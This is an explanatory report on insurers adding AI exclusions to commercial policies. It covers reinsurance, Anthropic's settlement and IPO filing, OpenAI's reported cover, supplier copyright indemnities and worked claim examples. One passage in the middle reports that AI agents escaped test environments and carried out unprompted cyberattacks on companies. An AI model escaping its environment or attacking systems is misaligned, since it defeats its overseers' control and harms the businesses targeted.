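Many commercial policies renew on January 1, so the 2027 renewals should give the first good picture of how widely insurers use the exclusions. In January 2026, the ISO forms had only just become available, and monthly filings hadn't yet peaked. Insurers have now had a year to get approval. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal, and in October brokers were urging businesses to check their cover, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). No figures for the 2027 renewals appear to be available yet.

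Competition could slow the adoption of AI exclusions. Big "I" describes a softening market, in which insurers generally have to lower prices or broaden terms to win business. If a client's renewal offer includes an AI exclusion, the broker can look for an insurer that will leave it out. McMullin told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions might make policies less attractive, and that policyholders' choices could influence how many insurers adopt them.

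Reinsurance could push the other way. Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers, and many of their contracts also renew on January 1. Suppose an insurer sells a $10 million policy and passes $8 million of the risk to a reinsurer. If the reinsurer then excludes AI, a $10 million AI claim costs the insurer the full amount instead of $2 million. Even an insurer comfortable with AI risk would have a good reason to add its own exclusion.

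*Silent AI risks drive product development and reinsurance review* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports a November 2025 prediction by the law firm DAC Beachcroft that reinsurers might exclude AI risks or attach conditions to covering them. In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re warned that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS, which gives reinsurers reason to worry about those insurers' portfolios. But these are a forecast and a warning, and there appear to be no published figures on how many reinsurance contracts exclude AI.

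### Insurers that still cover AI

Fenwick finds that insurers more commonly exclude AI risk, but that some expressly cover it. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI and makes the answers a condition of cover. McMullin expects some insurers to charge more for AI risk instead of excluding it.

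Cyber insurers have the strongest reason to avoid a broad exclusion, because criminals now use AI in many attacks and a cyber policy that didn't cover them would be of little use. On the day of the unsealing, *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) described a new Beazley endorsement that addresses attackers' use of AI but leaves open questions about the customer's own use. In October, the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argued for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber policies (Snape, 2026, *You can’t really separate them*).

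Marsh, a large insurance broker, has argued against broad exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. He also described "very limited claim activity to date". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that AI is often just one part of a familiar loss and can't be separated from the other causes. Marsh represents buyers, so it wants insurers to keep paying. But if claims have been as few as Doyle says, insurers are mostly reacting to losses they expect rather than losses they have paid.

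This is good evidence that insurers aren't retreating from AI in general, but weaker evidence about copyright. A policy that covers an AI-assisted ransomware attack won't necessarily cover a newspaper's suit over training data, so an insurer could sell more cyber cover while it stops insuring AI developers against copyright claims.

### Did the documents cause the retreat?

The unsealed documents could not have started the insurers' retreat. ISO had published its forms, Berkley had written its exclusion, and more than 4,000 records had accumulated before the public could read what Microsoft's Brent Hecht had written. Monthly filings peaked seven months before the unsealing. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement cannot explain the ISO forms either, because the company announced it the month after ISO published them.

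Insurers' stated reasons are also mostly about things other than copyright. AIG cited the breadth of the technology in its filing, and Bertram cited the unpredictability of its outputs. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by a single AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. That concern applies to copyright, but also to a faulty medical chatbot or a biased hiring tool.

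The ISO forms suggest that copyright was one concern among several. CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, and ISO could have stopped there if copyright had been the main worry, but it also wrote two forms that remove cover for bodily injury and property damage.

Copyright litigation still seems to have contributed. The Insuraviews presenters linked the Coverage B exclusions to deepfakes, other synthetic media and intellectual property claims. They cited a suit by Barkley & Associates, which publishes exam guides for nurse practitioners, against the study platform Quizlet. Barkley alleges that Quizlet used its test preparation materials without permission. Ross also used the Anthropic settlement to show that AI claims can reach billions of dollars. Insurers could learn about that risk from public lawsuits, without seeing Microsoft's internal documents.

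### Could the documents have had an added effect?

The quotations might still have persuaded some insurers to use an exclusion they had already filed, or to write a stricter one for AI developers. The most direct evidence would be a regulatory filing, an underwriting guide or a statement to investors in which an insurer mentioned the documents, but none appears to have become public.

Without a statement like that, the next best evidence would be a change in the pattern of filings. The documents concern the copying of articles for training, so they should have most effect on policies that might cover it, such as media liability and tech errors-and-omissions. They should have almost no effect on CG 35 08, the form for products and completed work. Suppose insurers filed 20 exclusions a month for media and tech policies before September 17 and 50 a month afterward, while filings of CG 35 08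 stayed at 20. That would suggest that insurers had become more worried about copyright in particular. If both rose to 50, a more general concern about AI would be the likelier explanation. (These numbers are invented. The Trades Coverage count stops at July 31, so it can't be used for this test.)

Even a rise limited to media and tech policies could have another explanation. Twelve days after the unsealing, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, and an insurer has more reason to react to an appeals court's decision on AI training than to Hecht's remarks. The approach of January renewals could also increase filings in the autumn, regardless of the news.

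Since the unsealing, insurers and brokers have had to worry about AI news more dramatic than an old email. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without being instructed to. In October, Saini reported that analysts were finding it particularly hard to apply traditional policy definitions to rogue AI agents.

The filings could also have had an added effect that doesn't show up in any of this data. Surplus lines insurers, which specialize in risks that ordinary insurers avoid, generally don't have to file their policy forms with state regulators. Large AI developers probably buy much of their cover from such insurers or through Lloyd's. An underwriter there could read the quotations from Hecht and OpenAI's Nick Turley, ask a developer whether its own staff had written anything similar, and then raise the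 price or refuse cover. The public would probably learn about it only if the developer disclosed it or the two sides later went to court.

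## What does the retreat mean for AI developers?

An AI developer that loses its insurance is just as liable for copyright infringement as before, because a copyright owner's right to damages doesn't depend on the developer's contract with its insurer. Under an exclusion, a large developer pays damages from its own cash, much of which came from investors. A small one may run out of money, leaving most of the award uncollected. OpenAI and Anthropic had too little insurance for their largest copyright suits even before the ISO exclusions took effect, so the retreat probably matters less to them than to startups.

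### Who pays an uninsured loss

A developer pays an uninsured judgment or settlement from its own funds, which mix revenue from customers with money from investors. If the company spends more than it earns, its investors effectively bear the loss, because they own part of a company with less cash. Their share may also shrink if the company sells new stock to replace the money. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested.

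A developer can set money aside for future claims, which companies call "self-insurance". The name is misleading because no one else takes on any of the risk. A captive is a more formal way to do the same thing, and if a claim uses up its funds, the parent company has to pay the rest.

If the developer can't pay at all, its creditors share what is left. Suppose a court orders a startup to pay $36 million, the statutory minimum for 48,000 songs. The startup has $6 million. It owes $2 million to a bank whose loan is secured on its assets, and $4 million to other creditors. After the bank takes its $2 million, $4 million remains to pay $40 million of debts, or 10 cents on the dollar. The songs' owners get $3.6 million. If the startup also had $10 million of insurance that covered the judgment, they would get about $13.5 million. (The example ignores the costs of bankruptcy and debts that US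 law ranks higher, such as some unpaid wages.)

An exclusion can hurt the copyright owner as well as the developer, because when a defendant has few assets, plaintiffs' lawyers often settle for roughly what its insurance will pay.

### What is known about OpenAI's cover

Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for "emerging AI risks". They cited people familiar with the policy, one of whom said the amount was much lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for a series of multibillion-dollar claims.

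OpenAI used Aon, the world's second-largest insurance broker. A broker finds insurers for its client and doesn't pay claims itself, so Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) was mistaken in describing Aon as the insurer. Aon wouldn't discuss individual clients, but its head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the Financial Times that insurers didn't yet have enough "capacity" for companies that provide AI models. Capacity is the total amount that insurers are willing to put at risk.

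The article appeared on October 8, 2025, almost three months before the ISO exclusions took effect, so those exclusions didn't cause OpenAI's shortage of cover. Criddle and Harris attributed insurers' reluctance to the size of the potential claims against such young companies and the growing number of enormous jury awards against large US businesses.

Even if the $300 million figure is right, the cover may be worth much less than that in a copyright suit. "Emerging AI risks" might not include copyright. If it does, copyright claims may have to share the limit with other claims, such as a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a claims-made policy that OpenAI bought later would normally not cover that suit. OpenAI may also have changed its insurance since 2025.

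Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had considered using investors' money to insure itself, and one of them said it had discussed setting up a captive. OpenAI said it had insurance and was evaluating different structures, but did not have a captive at the time. Meta, Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in the New York Times case, have used captives for older internet risks.

### How Anthropic paid for its settlement

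Anthropic used its own money for at least part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. One person with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the company was "partly" using its own funds. A year later, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement. Both phrases suggest insurers contributed something, but neither source gives an amount. The explainer site EconoFact also says it is unclear how much Anthropic will pay directly.

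Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion settlement either way. It announced a $13 billion funding round on September 2, 2025, a week after it announced the deal with the authors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis based on court records and company documents. Anthropic then put its annual revenue at over $5 billion, based on recent sales, so the settlement cost roughly three and a half months of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). At that rate, the settlement equals about eight days of revenue.

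Despite its revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a large payment then would have come out of its reserves. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

If Anthropic had lost the authors' case at trial, it could have owed up to $72.4 billion, the maximum for willful infringement of the 482,460 books. That was more than twice the $30 billion or so it had raised by October 2025, and its lawyers warned the court of "potentially business-threatening statutory damages". The same award would take about 55 percent of the $131 billion. Anthropic could pay it, but Rijo reports from the same filing that the company has also committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power.

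Listing on the stock market could also require Anthropic to pay the last $450 million of the settlement early. That money falls due early if Anthropic has a "qualifying funding event", and AllMind points out that whether a listing counts depends on how the settlement agreement defines that term.

### Reported cover and known claims

The table compares several claims with $300 million of insurance, the highest figure reported for OpenAI. The size of Anthropic's cover isn't public, so for Anthropic the figure is only a reference point. The last column assumes that the policy covers the claim and that legal costs haven't used up any of the limit.

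| Claim | Amount | Share that $300 million would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | 20 percent |
| Music publishers' second suit against Anthropic, at $750 per work | $15.9 million | All of it |
| The same suit, at $150,000 per work | $3.18 billion | 9 percent |
| News publishers' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, at $750 per work | $8.1 billion | 4 percent |

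The music publishers, including Universal, Concord and ABKCO, filed their second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. They accuse Anthropic of taking the songs from pirate sites, the same kind of copying that led to its settlement with authors. The complaint now lists 21,231 works, according to AllMind. The widely reported figure of more than $3 billion is the most the publishers could win, and would require them to prove willful infringement of every work. At the roughly $3,100 per work that Anthropic paid the authors, the suit would cost about $66 million.

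The minimum for the news publishers is $8.1 billion only if all 10.8 million articles qualify separately, which a court may not accept. If only 400,000 works qualified, the minimum would be $300 million. The insurance could then cover the full award, but only if the court set it at the lowest amount the law normally allows.

More claims are arriving. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic on August 28, 2026, also asking for up to $150,000 per work. Every suit an insurer agrees to cover may draw on the same policy limits, so a developer can't count on its full cover for each one.

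### What Anthropic has told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the best public view so far of how an AI developer describes its insurance. US securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose its important risks. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft of the same form in June 2026, and AllMind found none of OpenAI's finances in public documents in September.

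The disclosure that attracted the most attention is Anthropic's warning that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for catastrophic incidents involving AI, as reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The company says that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). The filing discusses dangers such as models that help people pursue weapons.

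That warning has little bearing on copyright. The insurance industry could afford a $1.5 billion loss, since a single hurricane can cost it many times as much. Insurers limit how much of a developer's copyright risk they cover because they don't know how to price it and fear that many claims will succeed at once.

Anthropic discusses copyright separately, stating that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how parts of copyright law apply to training modern AI models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright suits. The statement is reasonable even after the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence, because Ross's search engine didn't generate text. According to the post, Anthropic also asserts a good-faith belief in fair use. Anthropic could cite this assertion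 if an insurer argued that the company had knowingly infringed, but a statement from 2026 is weak evidence of what its executives believed when they acquired the data.

Companies write their risk disclosures broadly because investors can sue over a risk they left out, so a warning that insurance "may not" be sufficient doesn't show that Anthropic expects a shortfall. The report that its insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement is better evidence of a gap in coverage, because it describes something that has already happened.

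### Shareholder suits

A copyright suit against a company can lead its shareholders to sue it too. Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to mislead them. Investors who buy shares later on the market usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

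Damaging internal documents may be more useful to shareholders than to copyright owners. Suppose a developer tells investors that it trains only on licensed data, but an email later shows that its engineers used a pirate library, and the share price falls by $5. If investors bought 100 million shares while the statement was misleading and still held them when the price fell, they might claim $500 million, on top of whatever the copyright owners win.

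The remarks by Microsoft's Brent Hecht would probably not support a shareholder suit like that. Shareholders would need to show that Microsoft had made a misleading public statement that the remarks contradicted, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. Microsoft's investors had known about the publishers' lawsuit since 2023.

Directors-and-officers policies are the usual cover for shareholder suits, and WR Berkley's exclusion removes it for claims over what a company has said about AI. Developers may be paying more for the cover that remains, since Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses rising directors-and-officers costs. A company preparing to list its shares would normally expect to pay more, so the increase isn't necessarily a reaction to AI. If an insurer refuses to pay, the company generally pays for its directors' defense. If the company is insolvent, the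 directors may have to pay for it themselves, which could make it harder for a struggling startup to keep its board.

### Claims that come back from customers

A vendor indemnity can make a developer responsible for copyright suits brought against its customers. If a photographer sues a furniture shop over an AI-made picture, the company that supplied the image generator may have to pay the shop's lawyers and any covered award. According to Sellers, Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no maximum.

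One such claim is usually small, but a popular model has many customers. If 2,000 of them faced a suit that cost $200,000 to defend, the developer would owe $400 million in legal costs even if every customer won. (The numbers are invented.)

AI exclusions on customers' policies could increase this burden. A customer has less need of the developer's indemnity if its own insurer would defend it. If that insurer excludes AI, the indemnity may be the customer's only protection, so the customer will use it. The developer's own insurance may not help, because many liability policies exclude obligations a company takes on by contract, though some specialist intellectual property policies cover them.

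### Startups

A startup could go bankrupt over a loss that Anthropic could pay from a few days' revenue. It could also go bankrupt without losing in court. The software company CivilGEO filed for bankruptcy after its insurer refused to defend it, before anyone had decided whether it had infringed.

Startups also need insurance to do business. Large customers often require a software supplier to carry tech errors-and-omissions cover, perhaps with a limit of $5 million, and investors commonly want directors-and-officers cover before they invest or join the board. A startup whose policy excludes AI could lose a sale or breach a contract it has already signed.

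The customer might not notice the exclusion, because suppliers usually prove they are insured with a one-page certificate that normally lists policy types and limits but not every exclusion. A startup could satisfy its customer's purchasing department with a $5 million policy that excludes claims about its only product, and the two companies might not discover the problem until a claim arrived.

A startup can avoid most training claims by building on a larger company's model instead of training its own. It then faces mainly output claims and depends on that company's indemnity.

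### Does losing insurance make developers more careful?

People may take more risks when someone else will pay for the losses, a tendency economists call moral hazard. If so, a developer without insurance should be more willing to pay for licenses to its training data. Suppose a developer can license a collection of articles for $30 million. If it copies them without a license, it has a 10 percent chance of losing $400 million in court, an expected loss of $40 million. The table shows how insurance affects the choice.

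| Insurance | Premium | Expected cost of copying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40 million | License |
| $10 million limit | None | $39 million | License |
| $150 million limit | None | $25 million | Copy |
| $150 million limit | $15 million | $40 million | License |

Insurance makes copying the cheaper choice only in the third row, where the limit is large and the insurer charges nothing for the risk. Insurers say they have been covering AI without charging for it, but the limits are small compared with the possible losses. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage is about 4 percent of the minimum award if all the news publishers' articles qualified, so losing it would barely change the calculation. The retreat also can't affect data that developers have already copied.

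Developers were licensing data before the ISO exclusions took effect. OpenAI had signed multimillion-dollar deals with major publishers by September 2025, partly to avoid lawsuits, while Anthropic had disclosed none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. The threat of litigation seems to have been enough to prompt licensing without any change in insurance. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them". At that price, the 482,460 books in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. Anthropic had downloaded millions more, but even five million books would have cost $100 million, far less than the $1.5 billion settlement. A company that passes up that saving probably misjudged its legal risk, and losing its insurance wouldn't necessarily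 improve its judgment.

CSIS argues that insurance can make companies more careful, so the retreat removes a reason for caution. In its example, insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its building code and set prices accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to enforce it. An insurer could similarly charge an AI developer less for keeping good records of where its data came from, but an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check those records.

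This is plausible for copyright, because a few questions about pirate libraries might have exposed the problem that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. But it works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, and they have little data for that. IAPP found only initial signs that insurers were considering a company's AI practices when deciding whether to cover it, and people in the industry expected standard methods to take time to develop.

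Pressure could also come through customers' insurance. Testudo told Ross that it bases its prices for generative AI cover partly on which company supplies the customer's model. If insurers charged less to customers of developers that license their data, those developers would have a selling point. Testudo hasn't said how much the supplier affects its prices.

The stronger objection to the moral hazard argument is that losing insurance mainly favors the richest developers. Anthropic can replace a $10 million policy with its own cash, and a customer can rely on an indemnity from a company with $131 billion. The same promise from a startup with $5 million is worth at most $5 million. The Justice Department similarly says that only the largest companies might be able to pay mandatory license fees.

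Losing insurance may not make a small startup more careful either. A company with $5 million loses the same $5 million whether the judgment is for $50 million or $500 million, so it has little reason to guard against the larger judgment. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Mid-sized developers are the most likely to change their behavior, because they have substantial assets to lose but could not absorb a large award.

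Insurance is still a small part of the largest developers' advantage. A startup that wanted to compete with Claude or ChatGPT would need billions of dollars for computing power long before it needed a bigger policy. Losing insurance is more likely to determine the survival of companies that train smaller, specialized models, such as music generators or legal research tools. These models can be cheap to build, but training them can still involve copying thousands of registered works.

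## What does the retreat mean for companies that use AI?

A company that publishes infringing AI output is liable whether or not it has insurance. If its policy excludes the claim, it must pay the claim itself or rely on its AI supplier's promise to pay. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Adobe all make such promises to some customers, but a customer may not be protected if it edits an AI-generated picture or has a subscription that the promise doesn't cover.

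### How a deployer can infringe

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly display a work. If a furniture shop's online catalogue includes an AI-made picture that closely copies an illustration, the shop has displayed the illustration without permission. A court might debate whether the shop or the AI developer made the first copy, but publishing the picture is enough to make the shop liable.

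The illustrator must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the picture copies protected parts of her work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually ask whether the defendant had access to the original and whether the two works are substantially similar. A picture doesn't infringe merely because it shares her general style, since copyright protects particular expression.

A company that infringes copyright unknowingly is still liable, though its innocence can reduce the damages. Infringement depends on what the company did, not on what it knew, much as a person who crosses a private field is trespassing even if they honestly believe it's public land. If ignorance were a defense, a publisher would be better off never checking its pictures, and the illustrators whose work was copied would bear the loss.

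An artist who draws a similar picture without having seen the original hasn't copied it. AI makes this defense harder to use, because the model may have trained on the illustration even if the shop's staff never saw it. Courts don't appear to have settled whether that training counts against the model's user. A shop that can't find out what the training data included would struggle to show that it didn't include the illustration.

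AI developers have an interest in holding their users responsible for infringing output. According to Blaze Media, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in October 2023 that the analysis of infringing output "starts with the user", because there is no output without a prompt.

### Have copyright owners sued customers?

Early suits over generative AI generally targeted the companies that own the systems, not individual end users, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The large cases since then, such as those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have done the same. Microsoft faces claims over its chatbot Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, but it is not an ordinary customer because it is OpenAI's partner and also supplies AI.

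There appears to be no prominent lawsuit against a business over its ordinary use of a general-purpose model. Smaller suits may well exist unnoticed, because a dispute over one picture attracts little attention and usually settles early.

Copyright owners have good reasons to sue developers first, since one suit can involve thousands of works and a defendant with billions of dollars, whereas a customer may have published a single picture. But an illustrator who finds a copy of her work in a shop's catalogue sees the shop's name, not the image generator's. Forcucci (2025), in *Copyright lawsuits highlight potential risks for agents using AI tools in marketing*, describes suits by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery against the image generator Midjourney over copies of their characters. He points out that a tool that can produce a movie character could also produce one for a company's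 brochure.

### What the AI suppliers promise

The table compares five suppliers' indemnities. It draws on Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Google's Workspace terms (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Adobe's licensing terms for Adobe Express with the image generator Firefly (*PSLT*, 2024).

| Supplier | Who qualifies | Claims covered | Edited or combined output | Cap |
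|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Customers with paid Copilot versions, and customers building their own tools on Azure OpenAI or Copilot Studio with the required safeguards | Output | Conditions are in its Product Terms | The main contract may set one |
| OpenAI | Customers using its API or ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare | Output; training is less clear | No cover if the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's product or service | None |
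| Google | Paying customers of listed services | Output and training | Output must be unmodified | The main contract may set one |
| Anthropic | Paying commercial customers | Output and training | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes or from other companies' technology or content | None |
| Adobe | Customers who bought the right entitlement, for listed Firefly features | Output | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from any modification or combination | The main contract may set one |

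#### Which customers qualify

A company can pay for an AI product and still have no protection against claims that its output infringes copyright. OpenAI's output indemnity covers customers who use its API, a connection for building software on its models, and "Enterprise" customers, which OpenAI defines to include users of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not ChatGPT Business. The general services agreement applies to ChatGPT Business, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. But the general indemnity in the May 2025 version excludes claims arising from "Customer Content", which includes output under OpenAI's terms. An agency using ChatGPT Business may therefore have to defend itself if it is sued over an infringing picture the product generated.

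Google doesn't cover free use of the service. Google Cloud's list includes its Gemini, Imagen and Veo models on the Vertex AI platform, but only their generally available versions. Google and OpenAI both exclude preview or beta products, so an agency that tries a new image model before its full release does so at its own risk.

Microsoft has expanded its copyright commitment over time. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* says the commitment doesn't cover Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, but schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Studio copyright protection with conditions* says Microsoft added it on June 1, 2025. Adobe indemnifies only customers who buy an entitlement that includes indemnity, according to its *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2023).

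#### Training and output claims

Google and Anthropic expressly cover claims about training data. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* did too, but its May 2025 agreement refers only to claims that "the Services infringe" someone's rights. That wording may still include training, though a customer would have to argue the point. Another version took effect in January 2026, so customers need to check which one they accepted.

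This difference probably matters little to a shop or an agency, which is much more likely to face an output claim.

Most of the suppliers exclude trademark claims over output that a customer uses in business. In TechTarget's example, Microsoft's promise wouldn't cover an AI-made logo that happens to resemble an existing one. Adobe's broader terms for Firefly cover trademark, publicity and privacy claims, but they exclude claims that arise from "the context" in which a customer uses the output. An advertisement that seems to show a celebrity endorsing a sofa might fall within that exclusion.

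#### Required safeguards

Microsoft demands the most from customers that build their own tools. Customers using Azure OpenAI, its service for building on OpenAI's models, must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement. They must also test whether their tool reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant copying they find, and keep a report. Tools that write open-ended text also need filters that block known protected text and attempts to get around the safeguards, though image generators need no extra filters.

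A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met these requirements. The requirements don't apply to Copilots whose safety settings the customer can't change, so a shop using one of those has less to document than a startup building on Azure.

OpenAI and Google withdraw their protection if the customer disables or ignores filters and source citations. Under separate terms, Adobe does the same for customers who disable its filters in Experience Cloud, its marketing software (Adobe, 2025).

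#### Edited output

The exceptions for edited output matter a lot in advertising, because designers routinely crop pictures and add headlines and logos. Anthropic and Adobe exclude a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's change or combination. If a generator's raw picture already copies the illustration and the agency only adds the shop's logo, the logo didn't cause the infringement. The agency then has a good argument that it keeps its protection under either company's terms.

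OpenAI's exception contains no such limit. Its indemnity "does not apply where" the output was modified, so under a literal reading, a small crop could remove all protection. Adding a logo may be safer, because OpenAI's exception for combinations mentions other companies' products and services but not their content. Google covers allegations that "unmodified" output infringes. An agency that cropped the picture could argue that the illustrator's complaint is about the part it left unchanged, but Google could refuse to pay and make the agency prove it.

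Adobe's indemnity has an exception for output combined with other material. Yet Adobe (2024) lists Generative Fill, which adds AI-made content to a picture the user supplies, among the eligible features. If the exception applied to every such picture, the indemnity would be worth little. The more sensible reading is that the exception applies when the other material causes the claim.

#### What the customer should have known

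OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't indemnify customers who knew or should have known that the output was infringing. OpenAI and Google also exclude customers who knew or should have known that it was likely to infringe. An indemnity is therefore easier to lose than commercial general liability (CGL) cover, whose standard exclusion for knowing violations requires actual knowledge. If a designer overlooks a faint watermark, an insurer probably can't show a knowing violation, but the AI supplier can argue that the designer should have noticed it.

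When Google announced its indemnity in 2023, it described an exception for users who "intentionally" infringe. Its current exception also applies to careless customers. Google also won't cover use that continues after the copyright owner complains, so a shop that receives a complaint about a picture has a strong reason to take the picture down while it investigates.

#### AI agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents carry out whole tasks, but Google's terms give them much less protection when they do. Google's indemnity excludes claims arising from an agent the customer created, including one made by customizing an agent's instructions. If an advertising agency sets up an agent to write and publish a new advertisement every week, it may have no indemnity for the results, even though it would have been protected if an employee had typed the same prompts into Gemini.

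#### Making a claim

An indemnified customer gives up much of its control over the lawsuit. Anthropic chooses the lawyers and the strategy, and pays only for judgments and settlements it has approved. The customer can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. If the customer is late in notifying Anthropic and the delay seriously harms the defense, Anthropic may no longer have to indemnify it.

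If the supplier refuses to help, the customer may have to go to arbitration to enforce the promise. Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for informal talks first, but a defendant in a US federal lawsuit generally has 21 days to answer the complaint. The customer would therefore have to hire its own lawyers before knowing whether anyone would reimburse it.

### Can the supplier pay?

An indemnity with no cap is still limited by what the supplier can pay. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer still owes the copyright owner and has to seek reimbursement alongside the supplier's other creditors.

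Suppose a small image-generation startup has promised to cover its customers' copyright losses, and 100 customers each face a loss of $200,000, for a total of $20 million. If the startup has $2 million left and no other debts, each customer gets $20,000 and has to pay the other $180,000 itself. The same promise from a much richer company, such as Google or Microsoft, is far safer.

A court ruling that made AI output easier to challenge could strain even a rich supplier's finances, because customers would need their indemnities at the same time as the supplier faced its own largest losses.

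A company should also check who made the promise it relies on. Many small AI products run on a larger developer's model. If an agency subscribes to a startup's design app built on OpenAI's models, the startup is OpenAI's customer, not the agency, so the agency has only the startup's promise unless its contract provides more.

### A claim over one advertisement

Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator to make an advertisement for the furniture shop, and the picture closely resembles a registered illustration. The illustrator sues the agency, which spends $150,000 on legal costs and settles for $60,000, a total of $210,000. The settlement exceeds the $30,000 maximum statutory damages for one work when the infringement isn't willful because it also covers the risk that a court would order the agency to pay the illustrator's legal fees.

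The table shows how much of the $210,000 the agency would pay itself. It also shows what the shop would pay if it had made the same advertisement and the illustrator had sued the shop. Each row assumes that the company has no other protection. The CGL policy has no retention, while the media policy has one of $25,000, which legal costs count toward. (All of these sums are invented.)

| Protection | Advertising agency pays | Furniture shop pays |
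|---|---|---|
| Plain CGL policy | $210,000 | $0 |
| CGL policy with CG 40 48 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Media liability policy with no AI exclusion | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Valid indemnity from the AI supplier | $0 | $0 |
| Void indemnity | $210,000 | $210,000 |

If the shop's policy includes CG 40 48, the ISO form that removes AI-related claims from Coverage B, the shop pays for its whole defense and settlement. The form costs the agency nothing, because the standard CGL form already excludes most Coverage B claims against advertising businesses. An AI exclusion on the agency's media or errors-and-omissions policy is a bigger risk. If its media policy had a clause like WR Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, the agency would pay $210,000 instead of $25,000.

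Even with a valid indemnity, an agency that settled for $60,000 without asking the supplier might have to pay that sum itself. It might also have to pay for any legal work done before it notified the supplier.

The indemnity could be void if the designer had redrawn part of the picture, used a beta model or turned off a filter. The supplier might lose that argument, but an agency would have to weigh the cost of arbitration against the $210,000 it hoped to recover, and a small agency might reasonably accept half.

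If the agency has both a media policy and a valid indemnity, it should notify the insurer and the AI supplier immediately. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to recover the money from someone else, so the media insurer could pay $185,000 and then seek that amount from the AI supplier. The agency could also try to recover its $25,000 retention from the supplier.

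The illustrator may sue the shop as well as the agency. Agencies often promise to cover their clients' losses from copyright claims, so if the shop's policy has the CG 40 48 exclusion, the shop will probably ask the agency to pay. If the shop's lawyers cost $70,000, the exclusion could increase the agency's bill from $210,000 to $280,000. The AI supplier may not cover the extra $70,000, because the shop isn't its customer.

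### When a contract requires insurance

Clients often require an agency or contractor to carry liability insurance. An AI exclusion can defeat the purpose of that requirement without either side noticing. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says that most construction contracts don't address AI and rely on old assumptions about what a CGL policy covers. A contractor whose policy has ISO's broader exclusion, CG 40 47, could unknowingly breach its contract, and companies often discover the problem only after a loss.

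Whether there is a breach depends on the contract's wording. If a client requires "commercial general liability insurance with a limit of $1 million", a policy with an AI exclusion probably complies, but the client has less protection than it expected. If the contract requires cover "at least as broad as the standard ISO form", the policy probably doesn't comply. The exclusion is an optional endorsement that removes cover, so it isn't part of the standard form, even though ISO wrote both.

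A contractor that fails to buy the insurance it promised can face a second liability. In some states, the client can claim what the missing insurance would have paid, and the contractor's liability policy generally doesn't cover that claim. Even if the contractor's policy covers the client as an "additional insured", the exclusion applies to the client's claims under that policy too.

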